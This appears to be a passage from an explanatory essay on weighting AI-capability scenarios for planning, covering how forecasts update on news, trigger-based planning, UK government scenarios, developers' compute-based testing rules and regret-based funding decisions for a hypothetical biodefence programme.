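In the second and third rows, the four conditional forecasts stay the same. The forecaster has already estimated what would happen if there were a pause, so learning that there is one gives her no reason to change that estimate. When a large company cuts its budget, a finance ministry can therefore update its overall estimate in an afternoon by revising only the probabilities of the conditions.

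The test result is different because it is evidence about the mapping from conditions to capability. It raises the chance of a crossing in every scenario, from 80% to 89% in the first and from 20% to 33% in the last. It also makes the scenarios with growing compute more probable, because strong results were more likely in them. A planner who updated the conditional forecasts but not the scenario probabilities would get an overall chance of 67% instead of 71%.

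The last row assumes that half of each scenario's chance of crossing the threshold fell in 2027, and that the threshold was not crossed that year. The forecast for the first scenario falls from 80% to 67% because only one year is left. Forecasts with a fixed deadline therefore need regular revision even when there is no news about the inputs.

The same event often changes both the probability of a scenario and the forecast within it. For example, a government might impose a pause because a model came close to crossing the threshold in a test. The forecaster's 50% and 20% for the scenarios with a pause were averages over all the reasons for one, so both are now too low. Forecasters can check for this by asking whether the news would change the forecast of someone who already knew which scenario she was in. Someone who already knew there was a pause might still revise her forecast on learning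 the reason for it.

It can be hard to tell which part of a combined forecast a capability surprise should change. In April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long the best time horizon at 80% success would be by the end of the year. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the progress expected for the rest of 2026 had already happened. If Anthropic had used more compute than the experts assumed, only the weights they gave to the compute scenarios were wrong. If it had used the amount they assumed, they had underestimated what compute can do, and every conditional forecast that relied on the same judgment should change. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing the model's training compute.

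### What planners do instead of weighting

Governments and companies that prepare for dangerous AI capabilities mostly avoid giving explicit weights. In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues advise against debating precise probabilities. They recommend that planners agree in advance on observable events that would trigger a reassessment, such as an AI system completing several-week software projects without help, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either event would mean revising the assumptions behind the scenarios with longer timelines.

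Sarma and colleagues also warn against using such events as trip wires that set off a fixed response. Policy changed little after AI systems passed professional exams or quickly reached the top scores on benchmarks meant to last for years. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance at the time, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee.

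The software project example shows the difficulty, because AI systems do much better on software tasks that are easy to check than on work that needs judgment. The trigger may therefore have been met for one kind of project and not for another. A trigger with no consequence is also easy to ignore, which may be why the exams and benchmarks changed so little. A planner could commit to a process without committing to a policy, for example by promising to publish new scenario weights within a month of the trigger being met.

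Sarma and colleagues argue that the timing of a response should also depend on the field. Retraining programmes for workers can wait for visible effects on jobs, though governments have to build the systems to deliver them beforehand. Security measures should follow as soon as someone demonstrates a dangerous capability, and planners should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared is much worse than building evaluation teams too early. Planners would therefore give extra weight to the fast scenarios for security but not for retraining.

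The British government has gone further in avoiding probabilities. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, describes five futures for departments to test their policies against, and treats their likelihood as out of scope. The stated reason is that risk and uncertainty differ, and that collecting more data or calculating probabilities cannot resolve uncertainty this deep.

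The Government Office for Science's scenarios would be hard to weight by probability because of how they were chosen. For the first set, in 2023, the office combined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, giving 32 combinations. Analysts eliminated those that seemed implausible or incoherent, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 update rewrote the set around six uncertainties, including capability, security and global cooperation. A set chosen for variety can leave out the most probable combination. The office warns that the five are not mutually exclusive, since the real future will combine elements of several or move from one to another, so giving them weights that add up to 1 would make no sense.

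The report still contains some judgments about likelihood. One of its key findings is that a few large companies are expected to continue dominating the development of the most advanced AI. This implies that the office considers the Open Frontier scenario, in which many companies and countries compete at the frontier by 2030, less likely than some of the others, although it gives no figure.

A department that wanted weights could apply them to the office's three broader groups of scenarios, in which AI progress slows, continues or takes off. These groups don't overlap, at least by 2030. The economists' probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14% from Karger and colleagues don't fit them because the definitions differ. The economists' rapid scenario requires robots that can help in any home or factory in the world, while the British take-off trajectory concerns cognitive tasks. The British scenarios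 also leave out any action by the UK government, to let officials test policies against them, so the weights would describe a world in which Britain does nothing new.

AI developers have used a third approach, which replaces the compute forecast with a rule to test for dangerous capabilities whenever compute grows by a set amount. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to testing after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and at least every three months. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, that December, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind aimed in 2024 to test after every sixfold rise. OpenAI and Anthropic have since rewritten their policies, but the idea is still useful.

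How often such a rule requires testing depends on how fast effective compute grows. If a developer's training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold, and a fourfold rise takes about six months. The same rise takes less than four months if algorithms improve 16-fold, and 15 months if training compute stops growing and algorithms improve threefold. At all of these growth rates, a three-month calendar rule requires testing first. The compute rule matters mainly when a developer makes a large jump, such as a new model with ten times the effective compute of the last.

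A developer can follow a rule like this without predicting when the compute will arrive, but it has to assume that capability rises fairly smoothly with compute, so that an AI system can't go from harmless to dangerous within one interval. In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a fourfold rise in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by about 1.9. If the model holds, a sudden jump within one interval would be unlikely, but since 2024 time horizons have grown faster than it predicts.

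Triggers also have to leave time to act. A developer can tighten its security within weeks of a worrying test, so a few months' warning may be enough. A government that needs three years to stockpile vaccines has to start before any trigger goes off, so it must estimate how likely the early scenarios are.

### Whether to weight scenarios at all

The dispute over weights is strongest when money is limited. Consider a hypothetical biodefence programme that costs $1 billion and would prevent $3 billion of damage if a developer crosses the threshold by the end of 2028. The programme is worth funding if the chance of a crossing is above one in three. The chance is above that level in three of the four scenarios in the example, but it is 20% under slow compute with a pause. The overall chance is 55%, so the programme is worth funding.

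Planners who oppose weighting the scenarios by probability can reasonably compare the worst regret from each choice instead. If the government doesn't build the programme and the first scenario happens, it loses an expected $2.4 billion to save $1 billion, a regret of $1.4 billion. If it builds the programme and the last scenario happens, it spends $1 billion to avoid an expected loss of $0.6 billion, a regret of $0.4 billion. Building has the smaller worst regret, and the comparison doesn't require agreement on the probability of any scenario. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend measures that perform reasonably well across many futures. They also worry that planners who focus on what seems probable will settle on the futures they find comfortable.

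The problem is that the answer then depends on which scenarios are on the list. Someone could add a fifth in which the programme would prevent $100 billion of damage. Even if everyone gave that scenario one chance in a million, the regret from not building the programme would become enormous, while the expected benefit would rise by $100,000. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that a planner can defend almost any amount of precautionary spending by pointing to a catastrophic possibility, and that unnecessary precautions have costs that are easy to overlook. Planners who refuse to state weights are still choosing them, because leaving a scenario off the list gives it a weight of zero.

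The stronger objection to weights is that they can look more precise than they are. A minister who hears "55%" may not ask where it came from, and a 55% that averages 80% in one scenario and 20% in another calls for different preparations from a 55% that holds in every scenario. Publishing the weights and conditional forecasts beside the total solves most of this problem, because readers who disagree can substitute their own numbers.

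Many decisions don't need precise weights either. If the biodefence programme would prevent $10 billion of damage, it would be worth funding in all four scenarios, so their likelihood wouldn't matter. At $3 billion, the answer depends on the scenario, but the planner only has to judge whether slow compute with a pause is likely enough to reverse the decision. That scenario would need a weight of more than 71% if the other three kept their relative weights. The economists' quartiles for slow AI progress were 17% and 60%, and planners who disagreed that widely about slow compute with a pause would still all fund the programme.
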